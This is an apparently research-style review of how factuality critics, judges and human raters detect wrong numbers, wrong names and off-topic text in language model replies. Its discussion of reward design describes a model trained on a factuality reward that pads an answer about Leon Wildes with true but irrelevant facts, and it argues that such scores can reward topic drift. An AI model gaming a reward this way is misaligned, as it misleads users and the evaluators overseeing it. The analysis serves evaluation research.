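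Precision depends heavily on how common errors are, which is another reason to distrust results from planted errors. In Nikkei's planted set, 1,100 of the 1,200 articles contained an error. Very few published newspaper articles contain the kind of error that leads to a correction, so a critic with the same recall and false-alarm rate would have far lower precision on them.

In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) sort tests by whether their errors are natural, planted or "semi-natural", meaning that a model made them under conditions designed to provoke mistakes. They argue that a detector's score describes its performance on a particular test and can't be compared directly with scores from a different kind of test.

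### What would isolate the effect of a source

None of these studies measures how much a source helps with each kind of error. A direct test would start with natural errors in replies that have a known source, and sort them into wrong numbers, wrong names and topic errors. The same critic would judge every reply twice, once with the source and once without. It would get the original claim or question both times, because otherwise it could not detect a topic error. The test would also need correct replies, to measure false alarms.

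Suppose N is the critic's balanced accuracy on number errors and T its balanced accuracy on topic errors. The extra help that the source gives with numbers is then:

(N with source − N without) − (T with source − T without)

If N rose from 60% to 90% and T from 75% to 78% (invented figures), the source would improve detection by 27 points more for numerical errors than for topic errors. Numerical errors would be harder to detect than topic errors without the source but easier with it, which would explain the conflict between MisMitiFact and *RewardBench 2*. If numerical errors were easier both with and without the source, the conflict would need another explanation, perhaps a difference in how the two tests judge relevance.

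The test should use facts more recent than the critic's training data, or the critic may be able to detect errors without the source. A third condition with an unrelated passage of the same length would show whether the critic was using the source or just reacting to having more text. The sample would also have to be fairly large. With 100 errors of each kind, chance alone can move recall by about 10 points in either direction, and halving that takes about 400 errors of each kind.

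## How relevance is judged, and why true but off-topic statements pass

Relevance depends on the claim or question a text is supposed to address. Some of the best-known factuality checks don't use the question after splitting a text into facts, so a true but off-topic text can get a perfect score. Later evaluators added a relevance step, but comparisons with human labels suggest that these steps either miss most of the replies they should reject or discard many statements they should keep.

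### How FActScore counts facts

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict describes it badly. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed counting the supported parts instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Split the text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. Check each fact against a trusted source, such as Wikipedia.
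3. Divide the number of supported facts by the total number of facts.

If 15 of a text's 20 atomic facts are supported, the text scores 75%. A model's score is the average over the prompts it answered. Every fact has the same weight, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, restates this assumption.

Here are two replies to the claim that 122,000 people are sleeping rough in Australia:

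- "Only 7,636 people in Australia were sleeping rough, and 24,291 were in boarding houses."
- "In Australia, 47,895 homeless people were in severely crowded dwellings, 24,291 in supported accommodation and 22,137 in boarding houses."

The first reply refutes the claim but gets the figure for boarding houses wrong, so one of its two facts is supported and it scores 50%. The second never mentions rough sleeping, but all three of its facts are supported, so it scores 100%.

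Irrelevant facts can also hide an error. If the first reply then listed eight true facts about homelessness, its score would rise to 90%. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) found this pattern by recalculating the score after each fact in an answer. Answers that got the key information wrong started with low scores, which rose as correct details accumulated. Answers that left out the key information had high scores throughout.

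### Three ways to count an irrelevant fact

Min and colleagues also paid people to check biographies written by three systems. These raters could mark a fact as irrelevant, and did so for roughly 10% to 16% of the facts. The published scores count irrelevant facts in the total but not as supported, so these facts lower the score. The next table shows approximately what the scores would have been under two other rules.

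| System | Counted against the text (published) | Left out of the total | All counted as supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 49.5% | 56.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 64.5% | 67.9% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 85.4% | 87.8% |

The last column is an upper limit, because some of the irrelevant facts were presumably false. The choice of rule matters most for PerplexityAI, which searched the web and often copied what it found. About a quarter of its biographies contained a sentence unrelated to the person, compared with about 1% for the other two systems. One reply to a request for a biography of John Estes described William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*.

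The automatic version of FActScore has no label for irrelevant facts. A language model reads passages from Wikipedia and answers "True" or "False". The passages come only from the subject's own page, which can accidentally cause irrelevant facts to be rejected. For example, John Estes's page probably doesn't mention William Estes's acting career, so facts about that career would be marked "False".

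This defence can also reject true statements. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly says who directed *The Devil's Advocate*, a fact found on the film's page but not on Flaherty's. When the paper's human raters could consult the whole internet, FActScore agreed with them on only 70% of 786 facts, while SAFE, an evaluator that searches Google, agreed on 84%. But a wider search also finds support for true statements about the wrong subject. And the narrow search doesn't help with the reply about crowded dwellings, because the reply's figures come from the same page as the number of rough sleepers.

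### Filtering single facts for relevance

SAFE therefore has a separate relevance filter. It rewrites each atomic fact so that it makes sense alone, then checks whether the fact is relevant to the question. Only facts that pass go on to the Google search. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the whole procedure took about 28 minutes and cost $0.49 per reply.

In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) applied SAFE's relevance filter to five texts. It removed 11% of 211 claims, or about 23. Of those, 58% were relevant and should have stayed, and the rest were tautologies or not claims at all, so the filter removed no true but off-topic claims from these texts. Their own evaluator, VeriScore, does not use the filter. Zhao and colleagues also left it out of their evaluator, because they had not seen completely irrelevant statements in the replies of current models.

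That may be a fair description of models that haven't been trained to maximize a factuality score. But in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for accurate and detailed answers. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

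They responded by adding a third term to the reward:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × R

Here F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. R is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. λ is the weight on detail, and μ is the weight on answer quality.

Suppose λ is zero and the model can give either of two answers about Wildes. The first makes 40 supported claims, nearly all about immigration law, and gets a reward of 40/41, or 0.98. The second makes three supported claims about Wildes and gets 3/4, or 0.75, plus μ if the judge prefers it. The first answer gets the higher reward unless μ is at least 0.23. R also reflects overall quality, so the first answer might get μ too if it is well written.

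Chen and colleagues report that their method cut hallucination rates by an average of 23.1 percentage points without making answers less helpful. But when *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reproduced the method, the reward rose with the number of filler claims. That reproduction used only a tenth of the original training, so it may understate the relevance term's effect.

In the same paper, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers. The filter's labels agreed with people's on 86% of claims. It was correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

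Those percentages are consistent only if the filter removed about 30% of the claims in that check. In that case, it caught around 96% of the irrelevant claims but also removed about one in six relevant ones. Some of the drop in precision may therefore come from the filter's mistakes. SAFE's filter also wrongly rejected relevant claims, and MisMitiFact's topic critic may have made the same kind of error, if false alarms explain its low ratings.

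### Judging whether a whole reply answers the request

In FACTS Grounding, a test from Google DeepMind, judges assess the relevance of each reply as a whole. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, gave models a document and a request, and told them to answer only from the document. Judges decide whether the document supports every claim in the reply and whether the reply is "eligible", meaning that it sufficiently addresses the request. An ineligible reply counts as inaccurate even if everything in it is true.

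One request asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a research report. The ineligible reply says that wind energy is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too", which is on topic but too vague to be useful. Eligibility therefore covers more than relevance, and a judge that is good at spotting vague replies might not be good at spotting topic errors.

Jacovi and colleagues compared three judges with reference labels on both tasks. The table shows the share of replies that each judge classified correctly, calculated from the error rates.

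| Judge | Unsupported replies caught | Supported replies passed | Ineligible replies caught | Eligible replies passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 89% | 37% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% | 95% | 26% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 83% | 19% | 95% |

The paper does not state which of the two eligibility error rates refers to ineligible replies. The opposite reading would mean that judges rejected 63% to 81% of good replies, which is hard to reconcile with the small effect of disqualification on the leaderboard.

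Balanced accuracy was 69% to 75% for support but only 57% to 61% for eligibility, not far above guessing. Part of the gap may come from prompt selection, since the team chose the best of seven prompts for support and the better of two for eligibility. The two sets of replies may also have differed in difficulty.

The leaderboard disqualified a reply only if all three judges called it ineligible. On these test replies, that rule could have caught at most the 19% of ineligible replies that GPT-4o caught, and could have wrongly disqualified up to 5% of the good ones. Disqualification lowered models' scores by 1% to 5%, but with judges this inaccurate, the drop is weak evidence of how many replies failed to answer the request.

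These judges date from 2024. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) replaced them with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 for both tasks. When they compared the new judges with human ratings of whether a document supports a reply, each judge had a macro-F1 of about 65%. They give no such comparison for eligibility, so it isn't clear how much the newer judges improve on that task.

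Another part of the same suite, which uses questions about images, suggests that a judge does better when it only has to look for listed facts. People wrote down in advance which facts a good answer must contain. For example, one question asks what a pictured locomotive is and when it was introduced, so the answer has to give the model and the year 1949. The judge caught 83% of the answers that human raters found incomplete and passed 64% of the others. Its balanced accuracy of 73% is well above any result in the eligibility test, although the two tests used different questions and answers. This method requires someone to write the list of facts for each question.

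### Near and far off-topic text

The SAFE paper justifies its filter with an easy case, in which a model is asked about the Eiffel Tower and replies that the Nile is in Egypt. The reply about crowded dwellings is much closer in subject to the claim it should answer, since both are about homeless people in Australia and draw on the same statistics. The off-topic texts that Gemini wrote to train MisMitiFact's critic were similarly close, because they stayed on the subject of the evidence.

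Shared words are as poor a guide when judging relevance as they are for similarity metrics. A judge that relied on them might accept "In Australia, 122,494 people were experiencing homelessness", which repeats "Australia" and "people" from the claim and has nearly the same number. Alaofi and colleagues (2024) found that language models judging search results make this mistake, accepting irrelevant passages because they contain the query's words.

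A true passage can also seem relevant because it shares a name with the question. A passage about William Estes matches the surname in a question about John Estes, and everything in it may be true. In *R2VC*, Dixit and Pandey (2026) examined 250 errors by an automated fact-checker and found that the main cause was poor search results, especially evidence about the wrong entity. There the irrelevant text is the evidence rather than the reply, but relevance has to be judged in the same way.

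Showing the judge the source document may make it less likely to reject off-topic text that is close to the subject. Jacovi and colleagues tested the eligibility check with the request alone and with the document added. Adding the document reduced the share of ineligible replies caught from 37% to 26% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 26% to 8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 19% to 11% for GPT-4o. The judges became more lenient in general, so they also rejected fewer good replies, but balanced accuracy fell for all three.

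One plausible explanation is that a judge treats agreement with the document as a sign that the reply is good. This would especially affect near off-topic replies, because every sentence in them has a match in the document. The source document helps a judge check numbers, but it could then make relevance harder to judge. MisMitiFact's topic critic was given the evidence, whereas the judges that scored well on *RewardBench 2*'s Focus set were not.

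Comparing a reply with a list of facts from the source does not necessarily solve this. *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures how much of the relevant information an answer covers by collecting documents about the question, extracting facts from them and checking how many appear in the answer. For the homelessness claim, such a list would probably include the number of people in crowded dwellings, so the off-topic reply would get credit for coverage too, unless that fact had very little weight. *Beyond Precision* weights facts by importance, so the result depends on whether the weights reflect the particular claim or just the general subject.

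Starting from the claim is safer. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a fact-checker whose judge must report what share of the claim's assertions the evidence covers. If the judge returns "supported" without reporting that the evidence covers them, a program changes the verdict to "not enough information". The same rule would work for replies. The homelessness claim is that 122,000 people are sleeping rough, and the reply about crowded dwellings covers none of that. The rule still relies on the judge's report of coverage, so a judge that treats homelessness as rough sleeping could also get this wrong.

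Some tests of factuality metrics leave out topic errors on purpose. In *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues added more and more errors to correct answers and checked whether each metric's score fell accordingly. To keep the answers on topic, they left any part that overlapped with the question unchanged.

In their example, the question is whom the United States won its independence from, and the correct answer is a paragraph about Independence Day that mentions British rule. The first three altered versions change dates and other details but still say "British", and only the fourth changes it to "Spanish". A judge that scored only how well each version answered the question would rate the first three as highly as the original, and the test would count that as a failure. In their results, a metric that compares individual claims followed the planned decline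 better than language models that judged the answer directly. That is good evidence about how well the metric detects wrong dates and names, but a metric could do very well on this test and still pass an answer to a different question.

### Topic drift in long answers

Research on long answers uses "drift" for two different things. *Know When To Stop* (Spataru et al., 2024) describes a decline in accuracy, in which models state correct facts first and incorrect ones later. In topic drift, the subject changes, but every statement may remain true. The two are connected because a model can avoid mistakes by changing the subject.

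Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o was less accurate when it wrote longer biographies. About 94.5% of the facts in its 100-word biographies were supported, compared with 90.5% in those of around 500 words. They then tested three explanations for the decline.

In one experiment, researchers put a mistake in the first sentence of each biography, such as a wrong date of birth, and had the model continue. The mistake did not lead to more errors later. Afterwards, 91.2% of the facts were supported, compared with 90.8% in biographies with the original first sentence.

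In one experiment, language models were asked to write a section on a person's early life, followed by 200 words on the person's career. Lengthening the first section from 100 to about 400 words hardly changed the accuracy of the second, which went from 92.5% to 92.3%.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the model runs out of facts it can state reliably by comparing 400 words on one subject with 200 words on each of two. For early life and career, accuracy was 86.0% with one subject per text and 88.3% with two. The other pairs of subjects gave similar results, so they concluded that running out of such facts was the main cause.

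In these experiments, the prompt asked for both subjects, so the change of subject was not an error. But a factuality score would reward an unrequested change too. A model that has used up what it knows about a question can stay on topic and make more mistakes, or keep its score high by moving to a subject it knows better, as the answer about Leon Wildes appears to do. Training on a score such as FActScore could therefore encourage topic drift while appearing to reduce errors, and this incentive would be stronger when longer answers are required.

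### Why sentence-by-sentence checks miss drift

Drift can happen in steps that each look reasonable. Here is a reply to the homelessness claim:

1. "Only 7,636 people in Australia were sleeping rough."
2. "They were 6% of the country's 122,494 homeless people."
3. "Another 22,137 homeless people were living in boarding houses."
4. "In 2006, Australia had 89,700 homeless people."

The source supports all four sentences, so they pass a factuality check. They would probably pass a coherence check too, because each sentence is closely related to the one before. Only comparing them with the original claim shows that the last two do nothing to refute it.

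One remedy is to repeat the claim or question each time the judge reads a new sentence. The filters described above already do this for single facts, and their results suggest that it finds most off-topic statements but also causes many false alarms. For example, "122,494 people in Australia were homeless" is a topic error when it is the whole reply, but when it comes straight after the number of rough sleepers, it explains where the claim's figure came from. A judge that sees only the claim and this one fact cannot tell the two uses apart.

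Repeating the question before each paragraph, with the earlier paragraphs still visible, should cause fewer false alarms. To test this, researchers could have people mark where long answers leave the topic. A judge would then read every answer twice, once with the question only at the start and once with it repeated before each paragraph. Some of the answers would need to stay on topic throughout, because otherwise a judge that becomes stricter whenever it sees the question again would look more accurate than it is.

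The score that combines the judge's verdicts also has to show drift. *WinSyn* (2026), an evaluation method for company question-answering systems, has a judge label each statement as relevant or superfluous, then calculates the share that are relevant. The homelessness reply scores 50% if its last two sentences are superfluous. It would score the same if those two sentences came first, although a reader would then have to read two irrelevant statistics before reaching the answer.

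Recalculating the share after every sentence, as *All Claims Are Equal* did for accuracy, separates these cases. For the reply as written, the running share is 100%, 100%, 67% and 50%. With the superfluous sentences first, it is 0%, 0%, 33% and 50%. A reply that is off topic throughout stays at 0%.

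## How well human raters separate the error types

Scoring a critic on natural errors usually requires people to find and label the errors first. Raters may overlook an error, or notice it but disagree about its type. Overlooked errors make good critics look worse, because reporting one counts as a false alarm. Disagreements about type move errors from one category to another, which can change which type looks hardest to detect.

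### Three raters for each basketball report

Thomson and Reiter wanted their method of marking errors in basketball reports to serve as a standard for testing cheaper methods. They recruited raters through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and first asked applicants to mark a report that the team had already marked. To qualify, an applicant had to find at least 70% of the known errors. Of the 18 people who tried, ten made no effort, four found too few errors, and one passed but turned down the main job. The remaining three were men aged 30 to 60 who regularly watched or played basketball.

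Three raters each marked all 21 reports and earned US$8 per report, or about $20 an hour. The team tried five raters, but this raised the cost without changing the results much.

The next table covers the errors whose type at least two raters agreed on. It leaves out a few in minor categories.

| Type of error | Errors | All three agreed | Third rater marked nothing | Third rater gave another type or none |
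|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 | 124 (67%) | 42 | 18 |
| Name | 105 | 75 (71%) | 21 | 9 |
| Word | 80 | 29 (36%) | 27 | 24 |
| Context | 19 | 7 (37%) | 9 | 3 |

The raters agreed about equally often on number errors and name errors, and much less often on word errors. When two raters called something a number error, the third never called it a name error, or vice versa.

In most of the disagreements over numbers and names, the third rater had marked nothing. Thomson and Reiter looked at these cases and concluded that the rater had usually missed a real error. On average, a rater missed about 8% of the wrong numbers in the table and 7% of the wrong names. The true rates must be somewhat higher, because the table excludes errors that two or three raters missed.

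For word errors, raters had nearly as much trouble choosing a label as noticing the error. Some of their disagreements were about what a word meant. In a pilot test, raters disagreed about a sentence praising the Bucks' "frontcourt" because some thought the term covered three players and others two. The researchers tried a glossary but dropped it, partly because a rater who already knew what "frontcourt" meant might not look it up.

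These figures slightly overstate how well the raters separated the error types, because the team first corrected marks that broke its rules, such as a wrong weekday labelled as a word error instead of a name error. Another 21 errors had no majority type.

### One sentence with three wrong numbers or seven

The rule that raters should choose the reading with the fewest corrections works well when a single name is wrong. Thomson and Reiter's later shared task included a harder sentence, which began "The only other Raptor to reach double figures in points was Dwyane Dragic", then credited him with 22 points off the bench and listed his shooting figures, rebounds and assists.

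Two raters decided that the player was Goran Dragic. He played for the Heat, so "Raptor" was wrong as well. Three of the numbers didn't match his, and he had started the game instead of coming off the bench. They counted seven errors. The third rater decided that the player was Lou Williams, who did play for the Raptors. Seven of the numbers were wrong for Williams, and this rater counted nine errors in total.

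The rule favours the first reading, but a rater has to look up several players to find out which one needs the fewest corrections. Thomson and Reiter say it isn't clear which reading is correct in a larger sense. The choice greatly affects a critic's score. If a critic follows the third rater's reading and reports seven wrong numbers, at least four count as false alarms because the answer key has only three, even though the critic's reading is consistent.

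Sometimes the rule produces a tie between two corrections. "Joel Embiid led the Heat with 30 points" becomes true if "Heat" is changed to "76ers", Embiid's team, or if "Joel Embiid" is changed to "Josh Richardson". Either way there is one name error, so the count by type stays the same. But a critic that marks "Embiid" will get no credit if the answer key has "Heat" as the error.

### Correcting for chance agreement

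Raters who rarely mark anything will agree most of the time by accident. Kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters read the same 100 replies and each marks ten as off topic, but only six of the ten are the same. They agree on those six and on the 86 that neither marked, so their agreement is 92%. If each had picked ten replies at random, they would both have marked a given reply 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both left it unmarked 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56. If each had marked 50 replies, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 92% would give a kappa of 0.84.

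A kappa of 1 means the raters agree completely, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. Cohen's kappa is for two raters and Fleiss' kappa is for three or more. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure on the same scale. *HalluVerse25* (2025), a test in English, Arabic and Turkish, uses the usual labels, in which 0.60 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything higher is "perfect", which overstates agreement below 1. For the error types in the basketball reports, Fleiss' kappa was 0.79.

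### Agreeing that there is an error, and on its type

The basketball raters had few categories and clear rules. Raters agreed much less on error types in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021), a larger study of news summaries. Three raters read each of 4,942 sentences and decided whether it was true to the article. If they thought it wasn't, they chose from seven types of error, plus "other".

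When raters judged whether a sentence was factual, 91% of their verdicts matched the majority, and kappa was 0.58. That percentage can't fall below 67%, because with three raters and two possible answers, at least two always agree. At 91%, all three agreed on about 73% of the sentences.

The team then checked whether the three raters had chosen the same error type for the sentences that all of them had marked as wrong. Only 73.9% of the choices matched the majority, and kappa was 0.39. The raters often disagreed about the type even for these errors, which were presumably the more obvious ones because all three had noticed them.

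The categories probably explain some of this. In the training examples, the article says that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2014 has a "circumstance error", the category for wrong times and places. A summary that says the agency approved a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 has an "entity error", but a rater could reasonably call it an "out of article error" because the article doesn't mention such an approval. The study has no separate category for numbers or topic, so it doesn't show how well people would separate those errors from errors in names.

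Disagreement between individual raters matters less if researchers use the majority verdict. On 201 sentences, the majority's judgment of whether each sentence was factual agreed with an expert's at a kappa of 0.86. Pagnoni and colleagues don't report how well the majority agreed with an expert on the type of error.

More recent studies also find that people agree more on whether there is an error than on its type, but the gap can be small. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic questions and answers, kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a false statement, 0.86 for the broad type of error and 0.80 for the detailed type. These figures compare experts with the reviewers who verified their work, so the reviewers may have been inclined to accept the experts' decisions.

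Labelling is also easier when the rater doesn't have to search for the error. Abdaljalil and colleagues showed two native speakers the original text next to the altered one and asked them to label the difference. Average kappa was 0.83. *HalluVerse25* used the same side-by-side method, and its kappas ranged from 0.72 for Arabic to 0.81 for Turkish. Both tests have fewer error types than Pagnoni and colleagues' list, which must also have raised agreement.

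Some error types are harder to label than others. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) compared a language model's labels with people's on records of AI agents doing industrial work. Kappa was at least 0.595 for errors that a reader could confirm in one place, including factual ones, but 0.211 or lower for errors of logic and reference, which required comparing several steps. The study attributes the low figures partly to real ambiguity, because two competent reviewers can disagree about whether an agent invented a claim or reasoned badly. If the same pattern holds for other texts, people should agree fairly well on wrong numbers and names, as they did on the basketball reports.

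Published agreement figures may be higher than raters typically achieve. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024. Twenty reported high agreement, 15 medium and only two low, while 27 did not report agreement at all. Schmidtová and colleagues suggest that some teams with poor agreement may have chosen not to publish it. Only 22 of the 64 described any quality control, such as a pilot test or training for raters.

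### Numbers, names and topic in the same texts

No published study appears to have asked people to mark wrong numbers, wrong names and topic errors as three separate categories in the same texts. Scarecrow, by Dou and colleagues, comes closest. Ten people marked errors in each of about 1,300 paragraphs, most of them written by language models. They first had to complete a paid training course and score at least 90 out of 100 on its final test.

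The next table shows the most relevant categories. The first column of figures is for GPT-3's paragraphs under one standard setting, and a "reading" is one person reading one paragraph. The other two columns compare a single rater with the other nine, counting a word as a real error if any of the nine marked it.

| Category | Marks per 100 readings | One rater's precision | One rater's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
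| Off-Prompt | 33 | 88% | 31% |
| Bad Math | 2 | 72% | 14% |
| Encyclopedic | 3 | 22% | 3% |
| Needs Google | 97 | 78% | 20% |

Raters marked off-topic text far more often than known factual errors, and they agreed much more about where it occurred. When one rater marked words as Off-Prompt, at least one of the other nine had nearly always done so too. Recall is low in every category, partly because nine people together mark many things that any one person would not.

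Two measures of agreement rank the error types differently. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.99 for Bad Math and 0.98 for Encyclopedic, but only 0.71 for Off-Prompt. However, when one rater marked a word as Bad Math, a second rater did the same only 30% of the time, compared with 12% for Encyclopedic and 61% for Off-Prompt. Dou and colleagues warn that alpha may be deceptively high for rare errors. Alpha's correction for chance should prevent this, but they calculated alpha for each paragraph and averaged the results. A paragraph in which nobody marked any Bad Math probably counted as complete agreement, and most paragraphs must have had no Bad Math marked.

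The raters were told not to look anything up, so they could mark a fact as wrong only if they already knew it was wrong. They could judge whether a paragraph followed its prompt by reading both. A critic working without a source has the same advantage when judging relevance. The ratings therefore don't establish that people find topic errors easier to notice than wrong numbers and names.

Scarecrow also splits numerical errors across several categories. If a text says that an account with 500,000 followers lost around half of them, "some 4,000", the error is labeled Bad Math. A claim that nearly 100,000 astronauts live and work high above the South Pole goes under Commonsense, and a wrong but plausible count would go under Needs Google. Readers therefore can't work out a single figure for numerical errors from these labels.

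Raters can agree that a passage is off topic and still be wrong. Off-Prompt was the most common error raters marked in paragraphs written by people, and Dou and colleagues suspect a high rate of false alarms. One of the researchers reread a sample of marks of all types and judged that only 48% were legitimate in GPT-3's best text and 9% in the human-written articles. That estimate excludes marks for advertisements and links that had been left in the articles. If people raise many false alarms about relevance, a topic critic trained on their labels could do the same.

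Dou and colleagues also trained a small model on the raters' marks. Its F1 was 0.41 for Off-Prompt, close to a single rater's 0.46, but it detected no Bad Math or Encyclopedic errors. This is one of the few tests of an automatic detector on off-topic text and factual errors in the same paragraphs. The model did better on topic, but it had no source to check facts against, and its training data contained at least ten times as many marks for Off-Prompt as for either of the other types.

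*Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024) looked at omissions, which are closer to the failure to refute a claim. Raters saw a question, a set of arguments and a model's reply based on them. They marked whether the reply contained a hallucination and whether it had a coverage error, such as leaving out an argument. Agreement (alpha) was 0.73 for coverage errors and 0.60 for hallucinations. People can therefore agree well about what a reply lacks, at least when they have a list to compare it with, which raters who judge relevance usually don't.

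### Wrong names that readers miss

Readers often miss a wrong name even when they know the right one. Psychologists have known this for decades and call it the Moses illusion. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's.

Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, tested whether people notice wrong terms in questions, using four experiments with 914 people. Each person answered 40 questions, half of which contained a wrong name or other term. The instructions warned that some questions might have no answer, and every question included an option to say it had none. In the first experiment, people still answered 49% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong.

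Ignorance doesn't explain the result. In the second experiment, participants later answered direct questions, such as which biblical figure took the animals on the Ark. When Speckmann and Unkelbach excluded cases where a participant hadn't known the right term, the error rate fell only from 54% to 52%.

Carelessness also explains little of the raters' misses. In the third experiment, some raters gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. They missed 40% of the faulty terms, compared with 48% for raters with no money at stake.

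How closely the wrong name is related to the right one matters much more. In the original experiments by Erickson and Mattson, which Speckmann and Unkelbach describe, people often missed "Moses" but not "Nixon". A common explanation is that readers compare a sentence with their memory only roughly, and accept it if enough of it fits. If so, a reader would probably notice if a reply about rough sleepers named Nixon, but might well miss "New Zealand" in place of "Australia". Newspapers make the same kind of error when they print "Washington State" for "Oregon State".

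The illusion is probably weaker for raters who check a text against a source. Erickson and Mattson found that the error rate fell to 26.5% when they turned the questions into statements with the wrong name at the start and asked whether each was true. In the basketball shared task, a rater who had software to highlight possible errors found 92% of the wrong names. The experiments don't show whether people miss wrong numbers more or less often than wrong names. They do show that people can miss a mistake about a fact they know, so a rater who reads quickly and relies on memory could leave many wrong names out of the answer key.

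### Rewriting an answer instead of marking it

Answer keys sometimes leave out errors. Peisakhovsky and colleagues built their test of summaries from explanations that people had written for an earlier collection, and found that these often omitted mistakes. They therefore had a language model suggest further errors and checked each suggestion themselves. On 150 examples that two of them checked, they agreed 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. This method still misses errors that both the people and the model overlooked.

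Another remedy is to have raters correct the text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, took 150 Chinese-language answers from the Mu-SHROOM collection, in which earlier raters had highlighted the false parts. They asked 40 new people to make the answers accurate with as few changes as possible. Four people rewrote each answer, two using Google and two using GPT-4o. Any text they deleted counted as an error.

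| Share of raters who had to agree | Tokens per answer, highlighting | Tokens per answer, rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 195 | 269 |
| At least 75% | 87 | 226 |
| All | 30 | 157 |

Raters who rewrote the answers identified more text as wrong than raters who highlighted errors, however many raters had to agree, and about five times as much when all of them had to. Averaged over answers, two rewriters made the same decision about a token 75.6% of the time, compared with 46.2% for two highlighters. Liu and colleagues think rewriting keeps people's attention on the text because they have to produce a correct version.

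The gap in agreement probably overstates the benefit of rewriting. Up to six people highlighted each answer but only four rewrote it, and six people are less likely to be unanimous than four. The people who highlighted could consult Wikipedia, but not Google or GPT-4o. The agreement figures are also not corrected for chance. Two people who tossed a coin for every token would agree half the time, so 46.2% is strangely low. This may be because some people highlighted whole sentences while others highlighted a word or two for the same mistake.

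Deleting more text doesn't necessarily mean finding more errors. One answer named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as the first film that David Sandberg directed, and added that it had won the Palme d'Or. A rewriter put in the right film and deleted the sentence about the prize. *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or, so a rater highlighting false statements might have left that sentence alone, but the rewriter had to remove it because it was no longer relevant to the question. Rewriting may therefore be a good way to find true but irrelevant statements, which raters who look only for false ones will miss.

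Subject knowledge seems to matter more than whether people used GPT-4o or Google. Both groups deleted about the same amount, but people without a background in computing deleted about 25% more than those with one. Most of the people without a computing background had studied the humanities, and many of the questions were about history or art.

Liu and colleagues have not sorted the deletions into numbers, names and irrelevant text, so it isn't known whether rewriting helps more with one kind of error than another. Rewriting also wouldn't settle how to count the errors in the sentence about Dwyane Dragic, because one person could make it about Goran Dragic and another about Lou Williams, and both versions would be accurate.

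## Do informal language and varied subjects make critics less accurate?

The topic critic in MisMitiFact got its lowest rating, 2.93 out of 5, on Vicuna's replies to tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. Xu and colleagues suggested that the tweets' informal language and diverse topics might be the reason. But the critic got 4.08 on LLaMA-2's replies to the same tweets, so the tweets alone can't explain the low rating.

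### The same tweets with two different ratings

If the tweets' informal language made the critics less accurate, their ratings should have fallen for both models' replies. The table shows how each rating changed from PUBHEALTH, the collection of public health claims, to the tweets.

| Critic | Vicuna's replies | LLaMA-2's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Number | +0.21 | +0.25 |
| Entity | −0.11 | −0.10 |
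| Topic | −0.93 | −0.04 |

Only one of the six ratings changed much. The entity critic dealt with the same tweets and lost about 0.1.

The gap of 1.15 between the topic critic's two ratings on the tweets is probably not due to chance. Even if GPT-4o-mini's ratings were as noisy as possible, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.5 with 100 tweets, or 0.9 with 31.

The cause must therefore involve Vicuna's replies. It seems more likely that the critic objected to acceptable replies, or that GPT-4o-mini wrongly marked the critic down, than that Vicuna strayed off topic more often than LLaMA-2 and the critic missed it. When Xu and colleagues removed the topic critic, the two models' replies to the tweets scored almost the same for refutation (0.683 for Vicuna and 0.692 for LLaMA-2) and for faithfulness (0.775 and 0.773). If Vicuna had gone off topic much more often, its refutation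 score should have been clearly lower. This evidence is indirect, because GPT-4o-mini also produced the refutation scores and tends to accept irrelevant text.

Informal language could still have contributed if it changed Vicuna's replies more than LLaMA-2's. A model that picks up the style of a tweet may add sympathy, advice or hashtags, and a critic could mistake these for a change of subject. The topic rating fell by 0.89 more for Vicuna than for LLaMA-2 between the two collections. That is more than chance would usually produce with 100 tweets (about 0.7), but within what it could produce with 31 (about 1.0).

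### Other differences between the two collections

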